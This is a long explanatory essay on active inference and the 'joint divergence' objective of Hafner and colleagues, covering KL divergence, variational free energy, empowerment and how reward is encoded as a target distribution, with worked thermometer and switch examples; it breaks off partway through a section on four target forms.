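# Active inference and action as divergence minimisation: how a single objective for perception and action relates to reward maximisation

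## Background: agents, rewards and divergences

Active inference is a theory of perception and behaviour that developed in neuroscience around the work of Karl Friston. It holds that an agent perceives and acts by reducing quantities that come from approximate statistical inference. Machine learning has since produced a simpler, related framework in which an agent has a single objective, which is to bring the probability distribution of everything that happens to it closer to a target distribution. The agent does this through perception, which changes its beliefs, and through action, which changes the world.

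In the more usual account, an agent has two separate jobs. For example, a delivery robot estimates its location with Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities on evidence, and then chooses a route by comparing expected rewards. The estimate is judged by its accuracy and the route by its reward, and the mathematics doesn't connect the two standards. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* that both jobs reduce the same quantity, the divergence between the actual distribution of events and a target distribution. The question is whether an agent that minimises this divergence behaves like a reward maximiser, and if not, where their behaviour differs.

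### Distributions and divergences

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Take a room that is either warm or cold. Over the winter it is warm half the time, so its actual distribution is p = (0.5, 0.5). The occupant's target is τ = (0.9, 0.1), warm nine times in ten. (Wanting a room to be cold one time in ten is an odd sort of wish. Whether a distribution is a sensible way to write down a preference is part of the dispute.)

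The *surprise* of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, an outcome of probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.693 and one of probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.303. *Entropy* is the average surprise, and it measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

This is 0.693 for the actual room, the maximum for two outcomes. It is 0.325 for the target and 0 for a room that is certain to be warm.

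*Cross-entropy* takes the surprise from one distribution and averages it under another. If the room behaves according to p but the surprises come from τ, the average is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.204. Subtract the entropy of p and what remains is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ τ) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / τ(x)] = 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so an agent can lower it by making outcomes that are likely under the target happen more often, which lowers the cross-entropy, or by keeping its outcomes varied, which raises the entropy. Hafner and colleagues summarise this as "optimize a function but don't be too confident."

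The order of the two distributions matters. For the same room, KL(τ ‖ p) is 0.368. Changing the order can reverse a choice when the agent cannot achieve the target distribution, though the difference seems harmless here. For example, a forager has a berry patch to its left, another to its right and bare ground between them. Its target distribution over the three places, from left to right, is (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). It has only two habits available: sticking to the left patch, with distribution (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), or wandering evenly over all three places.

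| Habit | KL(p ‖ τ), actual first | KL(τ ‖ p), target first |
|---|---|---|
| Stick to the left patch | 0.479 | 0.802 |
| Wander evenly | 0.681 | 0.321 |

When the actual distribution comes first, sticking to one patch gives the lower divergence, because wandering puts a third of the forager's time on ground that the target nearly rules out. When the target comes first, wandering does, because a forager who sticks to the left almost never visits a place where the target puts half its weight. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the same effect for continuous quantities, using a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. Putting the target first gives a wide curve centred at the overall mean that covers both peaks, while putting it second gives a narrow curve that covers only one.

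*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) calls KL(τ ‖ p) the *forward* divergence and KL(p ‖ τ) the *reverse* when the target τ is fixed and the other distribution p varies. Language model training uses the forward form, with the data first and the model second. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model that gives zero probability to any sequence in the data incurs an infinite penalty, so training pushes it to spread probability widely, including over sequences it has never seen. The work on agents mostly uses the reverse form, with the actual distribution first. The penalty is then infinite if the agent allows any outcome to which the target gives zero probability. If the agent cannot prevent such an outcome, the divergence is infinite whatever it does, so a usable target must give some probability to unavoidable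 bad outcomes.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of sequential choice is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with finite sets of states and actions, a number of time steps, a distribution over starting states, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for being in each state. The next state depends on the past only through the present state.

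Adding a heater makes the room a small MDP. With the heater on, the room is warm at the next step with probability 0.9, whether it is warm or cold now. With the heater off, a warm room stays warm with probability 0.5, and a cold room stays cold. The reward is 1 when the room is warm and 0 when it is cold. The room starts cold, and two steps remain.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each time. Its *expected cumulative reward* is the sum of the rewards along a path, averaged over all paths, weighted by their probability under the policy. Leaving the heater on for both steps gives an expected reward of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Another policy switches the heater on only when the room is cold. Its first step also gives 0.9. At the second step, the room is already warm with probability 0.9 and stays warm half the time with the heater off, which contributes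 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The room is still cold with probability 0.1, and the heater then warms it with probability 0.9, which contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The total for this policy is 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.09 = 1.44, so a reward maximiser leaves the heater on.

Now subtract 0.6 from the reward for each step of heating. The steady policy's net reward is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. The thrifty policy heats 1.1 times on average, so its net reward is 1.44 − 0.66 = 0.78, which is now the higher of the two. A reward that depends on the action as well as the state still fits the definition because, as Da Costa and colleagues point out, the state can always be enlarged to include the previous state and action, and the reward then depends on the enlarged state alone. When the number of steps is infinite, one usually multiplies later rewards by ever smaller discount factors to keep the sum finite.

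In active inference, a "policy" is a fixed sequence of actions, such as on-then-off, chosen without regard to what happens along the way. The thrifty rule is a policy only in the ordinary sense, because its second action depends on whether the first one worked. Da Costa and colleagues call the active-inference kind an "action sequence", which keeps the two meanings distinct.

The thrifty rule also requires the agent to see whether the room is warm. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only observations that depend on the state, such as readings from a thermometer that is right 80 per cent of the time, and has to choose its actions based on those observations.

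Expected reward builds on the older theory of expected utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived in 1944 from axioms about consistent preference. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability under that option, and the best option is the one with the highest sum. For example, a walk with an umbrella might have a utility of 6 in any weather, while a walk without one has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the walker should leave it. At 50 per cent the expected utility drops to 5, so the walker should take it. An MDP has the same form, with the whole path through the states as the outcome and the total reward along the path as its utility.

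### Perception as the reduction of free energy

An agent with an unreliable thermometer must turn readings into beliefs. Write x for the reading and z for the true state of the room. The state is a *latent variable*, a quantity in the agent's model that is not itself an input. The model has a prior τ(z), which says how likely each state is before any reading, and a likelihood τ(x | z), which says how likely each reading is in each state. (The letter τ is the one used for the target above, because in this calculation the model fills the target's place.) Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the belief the agent ought to hold after the reading:

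τ(z | x) = τ(z) τ(x | z) / τ(x)

If warm and cold are equally likely beforehand and the thermometer reads "warm", then τ(x) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the posterior probability of a warm room is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

With two states this is easy. With a camera image and every scene that might have produced it, the sum that gives τ(x) is hopeless. *Variational inference* replaces the sum with a search. It picks a belief p(z | x) from some manageable family and adjusts it to bring KL[p(z | x) ‖ τ(z | x)] down. That looks circular, since the posterior is exactly what nobody can compute. The way out is to put Bayes' rule into the definition of the divergence. Writing E for an average under the belief,

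KL[p(z | x) ‖ τ(z | x)] = E[ln p(z | x) − ln τ(z) − ln τ(x | z)] + ln τ(x)

The troublesome ln τ(x) does not depend on the belief. Move it to the other side, and what is left is the *variational free energy*, F:

F = KL[p(z | x) ‖ τ(z)] − E[ln τ(x | z)] = KL[p(z | x) ‖ τ(z | x)] − ln τ(x)

The middle expression needs only the prior and the likelihood, both of which the agent has. Its first term is the belief's *complexity*, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and its second is the belief's *accuracy*, which measures how well it accounts for the reading. In the expression on the right, only the divergence term varies with the belief, so lowering F brings the belief towards the Bayesian posterior. Because a divergence is never negative, F cannot fall below −ln τ(x), the surprise of the reading under the model.

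Three candidate beliefs about the room, after the reading "warm", show the trade:

| Belief that the room is warm | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignore the reading) | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (Bayes' rule) | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 (trust it completely) | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

Ignoring the thermometer and trusting it completely are equally bad. The Bayesian belief reaches the minimum of −ln 0.5 = 0.693, and the other two beliefs are each 0.223 above it, which is their divergence from the posterior.

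Machine-learning papers usually maximise −F, which they call the evidence lower bound; *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that the two names refer to the same quantity. *Indirect Variational Inference* (2026), an application to workers' earnings, points out that the bound is exact when the family of beliefs contains the true posterior, but that the gap can be substantial for a restricted family such as bell curves.

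### Where the idea comes from

Treating control as a problem of inference is older than either theory. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, trace it to work that replaced reward with an extra random variable and then looked for the actions that made a desired observation most likely. The version most relevant here came from engineering. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, described a controller that sets the probabilities of the next state directly and is penalised for any departure from how the system would behave if left alone. The penalty, which measures effort, is the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities.

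Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, illustrates this effect with a coin. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The coin is fair if left alone, and the controller can bias it, but doing so adds a cost equal to the divergence from a fair coin. Leaving the coin fair gives an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time avoids the cost of heads but adds a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693, so it is worse than doing nothing. The total cost is lowest, at about 0.38, when heads has probability 0.27. The optimal action is therefore random, even though tails always has the lower cost. An ordinary reward maximiser that could bias the coin without the divergence cost would force tails.

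*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) expresses the entire cost of a path, both effort and state costs, as one KL divergence between the distribution of controlled paths and a reference distribution. Finding the best control is then an inference problem, so standard approximate inference methods apply. This family of methods is called *KL control*. One of the paper's demonstrations moves a tower of four blocks to a new position, one block at a time. The solution gives equal probability to shifting the first block left or right because the puzzle is symmetrical.

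Friston's free energy principle starts from the biological observation that an organism can survive in only a limited range of states. A fish, for example, soon dies out of water. To stay within its range, the organism must keep the surprise of its sensations low over time. It cannot compute that surprise directly, but it can compute variational free energy, which is an upper bound on it. It can reduce free energy by revising its beliefs, as in the thermometer example, or by acting so that its sensations match its predictions.

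On this basis, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, 2009) questioned whether a theory of behaviour needs reward. Their agent had no reward function, yet it solved the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car must get up a hill too steep for its engine, and its behaviour reproduced the policies optimal for reward. However, the agent was given a distribution over desired states, which somebody had to specify just as somebody has to specify a reward function, so the result is a smaller departure from reward-based theories than it sounds. Later versions of active inference choose among plans using a separate quantity, expected free energy, while perception still minimises variational free energy.

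Hafner and colleagues, including Friston, combined variational inference and KL control in a 2020 paper, revised in 2022. Variational inference had taken the inputs as given and adjusted beliefs, while KL control had adjusted the inputs and left out hidden representations. The paper's joint divergence covers both inputs and latent variables. The paper contains no experiments, so the case for this approach rests on derivations and on how many existing methods they recover.

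## One divergence for perception and action

Hafner and colleagues sort the variables of an agent's life into two groups. Whatever the agent receives from the world goes into x. The rest goes into z: estimates of hidden states, the parameters of the agent's model, its actions, its skills. The objective is a single divergence between two joint distributions over both groups,

J = KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)] = E[ln p(x, z) − ln τ(x, z)]

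where E averages over the actual distribution p. They call J the Action Perception Divergence; "joint divergence" is plainer. Other names are in use. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, calls the same quantity the free energy of the expected future, while Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, keeps that name for a lower bound on it.

The agent and the world together produce p, which factors as p(x) p(z | x). The agent sets p(z | x), which is how its internal variables z respond to its inputs x. It also influences p(x) through its actions, but it can't change the rest of p, such as the laws that turn an action into an input. The target τ normally stays fixed.

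When z is a hidden state, p(z | x) is the belief the agent actually holds about that state after receiving x, accurate or not. The belief that Bayes' rule would give is τ(z | x), which is part of the target.

For an example, take a room with a thermometer that is right 90 per cent of the time. Let z = 1 mean that the room is warm and x = 1 that the thermometer reads warm. The target gives a warm room a probability of 0.8, so the joint target is:

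| | Room warm (z = 1) | Room cold (z = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads warm (x = 1) | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Reads cold (x = 0) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

### Fixed inputs and controllable inputs

Split the target as τ(z) τ(x | z) and put both factorisations into J:

J = E[ln p(z | x) − ln τ(z) − ln τ(x | z)] + E[ln p(x)] = E[F(x)] − H[p(x)]

Here F(x) is the variational free energy of the input x, and H[p(x)] is the entropy of the inputs. So the joint divergence is the average free energy minus the input entropy.

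If the agent can only observe, it cannot change p(x), so the entropy is constant and lowering J means lowering F for each input. This is ordinary variational inference. After a warm reading, Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973 that the room is warm, and the free energy is −ln 0.74 = 0.301. After a cold reading, the best belief that the room is warm is 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.308.

Now give the agent a heater, and suppose it can use the heater to set how often the thermometer reads warm. The entropy is no longer constant, so it has to stay in the objective. If the agent's beliefs are exact, F(x) equals −ln τ(x), the surprise of the reading, and J reduces to KL[p(x) ‖ τ(x)]:

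| Share of warm readings | Expected surprise | Input entropy | Joint divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.824 | 0.693 | 0.131 |
| 0.74 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.301 | 0 | 0.301 |

An agent that minimises J matches the target's distribution of inputs, so it makes the thermometer read warm 74 per cent of the time, which is the target's share. An agent that minimises only the expected surprise maximises the probability of its inputs, so it makes the thermometer always read warm. Hafner and colleagues see this as a central difference from active inference, whose expected free energy, as they write it, lacks the entropy term.

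The 74 per cent figure depends on the agent's ability to randomise. If every available plan makes the reading certain, the entropy is always zero and J is lowest for permanent warmth, at 0.301, compared with 1.347 for permanent cold. More generally, Hafner and colleagues point out that matching reduces to maximising whenever the agent's actions don't affect the noise in the inputs.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call the two kinds of objective *divergence* and *evidence* objectives. In their simulation, the desired distribution has two peaks, at 1 and 4, and the agent can shape its distribution over future outcomes as two bell curves of any position and width. The agent concentrates this whole distribution in a spike at the mode of the desired distribution under the evidence objective,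 but reproduces both peaks almost exactly under the divergence objective. The difference disappears when the desired distribution narrows to a spike.

Millidge and colleagues also use the divergence objective to explain *probability matching*, which psychologists find in choice experiments. If one option pays off 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, a reward maximiser always takes the better one, but people often take the worse one about one time in ten. The divergence objective produces this behaviour only with particular targets. Someone who takes the better option nine times in ten gets a payoff 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time, so if the target concerns payoffs, a divergence minimiser behaves this way only when the target probability of a payoff is 0.82. At 0.9 or above, it takes the better option every time. A target over the choices themselves would have to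 put them at nine to one already. The explanation therefore depends on having a good reason to pick such a target, and they fit no choice data that might supply one.

Maximising the probability of inputs also faces the *dark-room problem*. *The Problems with Prediction* gives the naive form: if action serves to minimise surprise, why don't creatures act to minimise stimulation in general? The entropy term is only a partial answer, because a matching agent will leave the dark room if its target is broad but stay if its target is a dark room.

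### Preferences and information

The same divergence also divides into a term for preferences and a term for information. Group ln p(x) with ln τ(x | z) instead of setting it apart:

J = E KL[p(z | x) ‖ τ(z)] − E[ln τ(x | z) − ln p(x)]

The preference term is small when the agent's beliefs stay close to those the target favours before any input. The subtracted term is a lower bound on the *mutual information* between x and z, which measures how much knowing one variable helps to predict the other:

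I(x; z) = E[ln p(x | z) − ln p(x)]

The mutual information between inputs x and latent variables z is zero when they are independent. Replacing p(x | z) with the target's τ(x | z) in the expression for mutual information lowers its value by E KL[p(x | z) ‖ τ(x | z)], which is never negative, so the result is a lower bound. The bound is tight when the target and actual distributions of inputs given latent variables match.

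Factorising both distributions in the other order, as p(z) p(x | z) and τ(x) τ(z | x), gives

J = E KL[p(x | z) ‖ τ(x)] − E[ln τ(z | x) − ln p(z)]

The preferences are now over inputs, and the information bound compares the belief about z after the input with the belief before it, but the total is the same.

Hafner and colleagues conclude that minimising J with an *expressive* target, meaning one in which inputs and latent variables depend on each other, maximises the mutual information between them. The thermometer shows how far this holds. With exact beliefs, the decomposition that puts preferences on latent variables gives:

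| Share of warm readings | Latent preference term | Information bound | Mutual information | Joint divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.351 | 0.220 | 0.282 | 0.131 |
| 0.74 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.136 | −0.165 | 0 | 0.301 |

An agent that always gets warm readings learns nothing from them, and moving from 1.00 to 0.74 does bring information. But the mutual information is higher still at 0.50, and the agent accepts less to reach the target, so it is too strong to say that the agent maximises mutual information. At the optimum, the mutual information equals its value under the target, here 0.248.

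Kenny reaches the same conclusion algebraically. Minimising the divergence can be expected to increase the information gain, but is not guaranteed to. This is partly because the two are related only by an inequality, and partly because the preference term also depends on the agent's distribution, so improving one term may worsen the other.

With a *factorised* target, τ(x) τ(z), the effect on information reverses:

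J = KL[p(x) ‖ τ(x)] + KL[p(z) ‖ τ(z)] + I(x; z)

The objective now penalises mutual information. Hafner and colleagues classify maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as an example of this. In that method, an agent pursues reward while keeping its actions as random as possible.

Millidge and colleagues divide J in one more way, which separates the agent's inputs from the quality of its beliefs:

J = KL[p(x) ‖ τ(x)] + E KL[p(z | x) ‖ τ(z | x)]

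If beliefs are exact, the second divergence is zero and the objective depends only on how closely actual inputs match preferred ones. The information term is therefore one part of a total, where the preference term can cancel it, rather than a separate drive added to the agent's preferences.

### Past and future inputs

Perception works on inputs that have arrived, and exploration on those that have not. To separate them, write x₁ for past inputs and x₂ for future ones. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence splits exactly:

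J = KL[p(x₁, z) ‖ τ(x₁, z)] + E KL[p(x₂ | x₁, z) ‖ τ(x₂ | x₁, z)]

The past part is the free energy of the past inputs, apart from an entropy that nobody can now change. For the future part, Bayes' rule gives

τ(x₂ | x₁, z) = τ(x₂ | x₁) τ(z | x₁, x₂) / τ(z | x₁)

and substituting this turns the future part into

E KL[p(x₂ | x₁, z) ‖ τ(x₂ | x₁)] − E[ln τ(z | x₁, x₂) − ln τ(z | x₁)]

Minimising the divergence steers future inputs towards preferred ones. The subtracted average is the *information gain*, which is how much future inputs are expected to improve the belief about z. Hafner and colleagues use the agent's actual belief p(z | x₁) instead of the exact posterior τ(z | x₁) used in this derivation. Their version is an upper bound on J and equals J when the agent's inference from past inputs is exact.

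Suppose the agent has no readings yet, believes with probability 0.8 that the room is warm, and can consult either the good thermometer or a broken one that reads warm or cold at random. The agent's model treats both as 90 per cent reliable. For the good thermometer, the preference term and the information gain are both 0.248, so J is 0. The broken one has a lower, and therefore better, preference term of 0.131, but its information term is −0.380, because the agent would use the model to draw confident conclusions from noise. Its J is 0.131 + 0.380 = 0.511, so the agent consults the good thermometer.

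Hafner and colleagues use the split to argue that an agent that learns representations from past inputs should also seek future inputs that are informative about those representations. Otherwise, its objective changes over time, because future inputs become past ones. They criticise Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic on these grounds, since it combines representation learning with control but leaves out the information that future inputs will carry.

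The information gain is real only if future inputs depend on z in the distribution the agent uses to score them. Kenny builds in this dependence for models with hidden states. Predicted observations follow the model's likelihood given the state, and the agent can choose among distributions over states. The observations then contribute no divergence of their own, so the future part of J reduces to a divergence between predicted and target states. In Kenny's formulation, J is exactly the free energy of the observations so far plus this divergence.

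Hafner and colleagues are less precise when z stands for the parameters of a model. They write the actual distribution as a belief over parameters multiplied by a separate distribution over inputs. Taken literally, this makes parameters and inputs independent, so their mutual information is zero and the bound on it cannot be positive. The information gain appears when the agent plans with imagined futures, drawing parameters from its belief and then inputs from the model with those parameters.

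### Empowerment and other known objectives

Different choices of z and τ turn J into objectives that researchers had proposed separately. *Empowerment*, the influence of an agent's actions on its future inputs, is worth deriving in full because the derivation also exposes a weakness.

Let the latent variable be the action a. The actual distribution is p(a) p(x | a), the agent's policy times the world's response. For the target, take τ(x) τ(a | x), where τ(a | x) is a *reverse predictor* that guesses the action from the inputs that followed it. Then

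J = E[ln p(a) + ln p(x | a) − ln τ(x) − ln τ(a | x)]

= E KL[p(x | a) ‖ τ(x)] − E[ln τ(a | x) − ln p(a)]

The subtracted term is a lower bound on I(a; x), the mutual information between actions and inputs. It is large when the agent takes many different actions and each can be recognised from the inputs.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) states the original definition of empowerment as a channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities could achieve. This measures how much influence an agent could have, whereas the term in J measures how much it does have. Hafner and colleagues also extend the definition from one later moment to the whole sequence of future inputs.

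Consider a lamp and a switch that the lamp obeys 90 per cent of the time. The target has no preference between light and dark, so τ(x) is 0.5 for each, and the agent has learned the best possible reverse predictor. Compare three behaviours, one of which uses a different, dead switch under a lamp that flickers at random:

| Behaviour | Preference term | Mutual information | Joint divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
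| Flick the working switch at random | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Hold the working switch on | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Flick the dead switch at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers flicking the working switch to holding it on, as empowerment requires, but it is indifferent between a switch that works and one that doesn't. Kiefer explains empowerment as variety of outcomes combined with control over them. Formally, I(a; x) is H(x), the entropy of the inputs, minus H(x | a), the entropy that remains once the action is known. In this example the preference term is ln 2 − H(x | a). Subtracting the mutual information cancels the control part, H(x | a), and leaves J = ln 2 − H(x). J therefore depends only on variety, and a flickering lamp provides as much variety as a working switch.

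Hafner and colleagues say that the empowerment objective avoids actions with no predictable effect. That is true of the information term alone, but not of the total objective when the reverse predictor is learned and the input preferences are uniform. If the reverse predictor is instead fixed in advance, so that the action and the lamp agree with probability 0.9 under the target, flicking the dead switch gives a divergence of 0.511, while flicking the working one still gives zero. To make the agent seek control, the designer therefore has to specify in the target that inputs depend on actions.

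The table below, adapted from the survey by Hafner and colleagues, gives the other cases. A *skill* is a choice that shapes a sequence of actions, such as "go left" for the next fifty steps.

| Latent variable | Target | What the joint divergence contributes | Example methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Preferences over inputs | Preferred inputs and varied inputs | KL control |
| Actions | Factorised: reward and a prior over actions | Reward and random actions (maximum-entropy reinforcement learning) | Soft Actor-Critic |
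| Actions | Expressive: actions predicted from inputs | Empowerment | VIM |
| Skills | Expressive: skills predicted from inputs | Skill discovery: behaviours that an observer could tell apart by their results | VIC, DIAYN |
| Hidden states | Expressive: a model of states and inputs | Past: representation learning. Future: information gain about the state | NDIGO |
| Model parameters | Expressive: a model with uncertain parameters | Past: model learning. Future: information gain about the parameters | VIME, Plan2Explore |

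Actions and skills have no entry for the past because an agent knows what it has already done. The agent never observes hidden states or parameters, so it continues to use past inputs to form beliefs about them.

The derivation for skill discovery resembles the one for empowerment. The agent picks a skill z and acts on it, and the reverse predictor estimates z from the inputs. Two skills with the same results are indistinguishable, so the information term favours skills with different results. J also includes a term for preferred inputs and a penalty for actions that stray from a prior, neither of which is part of skill discovery. The table therefore lists what one term of J contributes. An agent that minimised the whole of J could behave differently from the published method, as the lamp example shows for empowerment.

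### What the objective rules out

Hafner and colleagues concede that the KL divergence can describe any converged system. If the target is the system's own distribution, the divergence is zero, even for a stone. The same is true of the agent that always keeps the thermometer reading warm, which fails to match a target of 0.74 but perfectly matches a target of 1. Calling a system a divergence minimiser is therefore uninformative unless something other than its behaviour determines the target.

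The free energy principle faces the same objection. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as the statement that any dynamical system can be interpreted as performing Bayesian inference on its surroundings. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and says its proponents accept this. A commenter there replies that Hamiltonian mechanics, a standard formulation of classical physics, is almost a tautology too.

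The reply is partly persuasive, because a general formalism can be useful without being refutable. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) suggests judging such principles by the simplicity of the descriptions they yield. Physicists derive motion from the principle of least action, in which a function called the Lagrangian describes the system. One could invent a "Principle of Prime Action", under which everything moves so that the action is a prime number, and for any observed path find a Lagrangian that fits. Neither principle can be refuted, but least action gives simple Lagrangians for simple systems.

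By that standard, a target is worth having when it is simpler than the behaviour it explains, which a target copied from the behaviour never is. The target in the thermometer example is slightly simpler, because two numbers, 0.8 and 0.9, determine four: the agent's belief before any reading, its belief after a warm reading, its belief after a cold reading, and the share of warm readings it will bring about.

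The example also contains a prediction that could fail. Suppose an observer measures the agent's belief in a warm room as 0.8 before any reading, 0.973 after a warm one and 0.308 after a cold one. Under the model, the two later beliefs must average to the earlier one when weighted by how often each reading occurs. The weight on warm readings is therefore

(0.8 − 0.308) / (0.973 − 0.308) = 0.74

So we can predict from the agent's beliefs alone how often it will make the thermometer read warm. If it has full control of the thermometer but makes it read warm at a different frequency, it is not minimising J with that model as its target. This prediction need not hold for an agent with separate beliefs and desires.

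The prediction fails if the target may also contain a free reward. Hafner and colleagues allow a factor exp(r(x)) in the target, which they say shapes the inputs without affecting the latent variables in the model. A suitable r can then move the preferred share of warm readings anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing any of the three beliefs. The free reward makes the framework more convenient for engineers, who usually have a task in mind, but it removes the link between belief and action that gave the single target its content.

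Their remaining proposal is that intelligent agents use expressive models as targets, with no need for task rewards. This implies that an agent will settle into a niche where it meets inputs in proportion to how well its class of models can predict them, so an agent with a richer class should end up with a wider range of inputs. Experimenters could test this on artificial agents, provided they specify the class of models before observing the behaviour.

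The proposal also depends on how the agent learns its model. If it learns a single best estimate of each parameter, the target can shift to match the agent's behaviour. The agent keeps the thermometer warm, learns that it always reads warm, and brings J to zero without leaving its dark room. Hafner and colleagues reply that information gain about latent variables prevents this kind of collapse. This works if the parameters are latent variables with a fixed prior, and the strength of the effect is easy to calculate.

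Let w be the unknown chance of a warm reading, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The target probability of n warm readings in a row is the average of wⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). An agent with exact beliefs that guarantees such a run therefore has J = ln(n + 1), which is 2.40 for ten readings and 4.62 for a hundred. An agent that matches the target has J = 0. J keeps growing with the length of the run, but the average per reading falls from 0.24 to 0.046, so the pressure to leave weakens the longer the agent stays.

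Many published methods fit into J, but without experiments this shows only that J is broad. It does not show that an agent that minimises all of J would learn faster or act better than one with separate objectives for perception and action. On their project page, Hafner and colleagues recommend that researchers derive new objectives from the joint divergence, because this makes the target explicit and identifies the terms needed to reach it. This advice is more modest and easier to defend, and it can help a designer even if J is not the true objective of any animal.

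Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the KL divergence is a further assumption. Much of the case for it is mathematical convenience. Its logarithm turns products of probabilities into sums, which every decomposition above relies on. Putting the actual distribution first also lets an agent estimate the averages from its own experience. Hafner and colleagues connect the entropy term with risk sensitivity and limits on computation, which gives reasons to include some such term but doesn't favour KL over other divergences.

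The choice of divergence, like the order of the two distributions, affects where the agent ends up only when the target is out of reach. Suppose the target is warm readings 74 per cent of the time, but the heater has only two settings, which give warm readings 50 and 95 per cent of the time. The KL divergence from the target is 0.131 for the first setting and 0.155 for the second, so an agent minimising it picks the first. *Total variation*, another common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0.24 for the first setting and 0.21 for the second, so an agent minimising total variation picks the second.

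Researchers also use other measures. *The f-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2021) trains agents with f-divergences, a family that includes KL and total variation, but it compares two policies, not the joint distributions in J. Kenny points out that planning with the target first in the KL divergence takes much less computation when the preferred distribution has a simple form. Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on a random draw from its beliefs, also minimises the divergence in that order. Hafner and colleagues leave comparing objectives based on other divergences to future work.

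## Reward written as a target distribution

Engineers usually start from a reward, so they need a rule that turns a reward into a target. The standard rule exponentiates it. If r(x) is the reward for x, which may be a single state or a whole path, the target is

τ(x) = exp(β r(x)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(β r(x)) over every x, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how sharply the target favours high reward. The divergence becomes

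KL(p ‖ τ) = E[ln p(x)] − β E[r(x)] + ln Z = ln Z − (β E[r(x)] + H(p))

Z doesn't depend on what the agent does, so minimising this divergence means maximising β times the expected reward plus the entropy. The target uses an exponential because the divergence takes the target's logarithm, which turns it back into a reward. Rewards add along a path, so their exponentials multiply, which also lets a designer build the target one step at a time.

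In the room example, if the reward is 1 for warmth and 0 for cold, the target probability of warmth is 0.731 at β = 1, 0.9 at β = 2.20 and 0.993 at β = 5. This reward with β = 2.20 therefore describes the occupant who wanted warmth nine times in ten.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the target alone, because Z grows by the same factor. Doubling every reward does change it, exactly as doubling β would. A reward maximiser makes the same choices after either change, so a divergence minimiser needs one more fact about the reward, namely its scale. (As β grows, the entropy counts for less, and behaviour approaches reward maximisation.)

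### Four targets

A designer can multiply the exponentiated reward by other factors in the target distribution. Hafner and colleagues describe four versions of this target, which differ in how much of the entropy remains in the objective.

The target above encodes reward alone, and they use the name KL control only for this case. The agent maximises the sum of β times expected reward and the entropy of its states, so it favours variety in them.

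**Reward times passive dynamics.** Let τ₀(x) be the distribution of states when nobody intervenes. With a target proportional to exp(β r(x)) τ₀(x),

J = KL(p ‖ τ₀) − β E[r(x)] + ln Z

The objective now penalises the agent for departing from τ₀ instead of rewarding it for variety. This is Todorov's version. In his coin example, with a reward of −1 for heads and 0 for tails, the target weights are 0.5 × e⁻¹ = 0.184 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The probability of heads is therefore 0.184 / 0.684 = 0.27, the optimum found earlier. If τ₀ is uniform, the penalty is a constant minus the entropy, so the target is the same as the first one.

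**Reward times the world's dynamics and an action prior.** Here actions a become variables in their own right. The actual distribution is the policy π(a) times the world's response p(x | a), and the target is proportional to exp(β r(x)) p(x | a) τ(a). The world's response appears in both and cancels:

J = KL[π(a) ‖ τ(a)] − β E[r(x)] + ln Z

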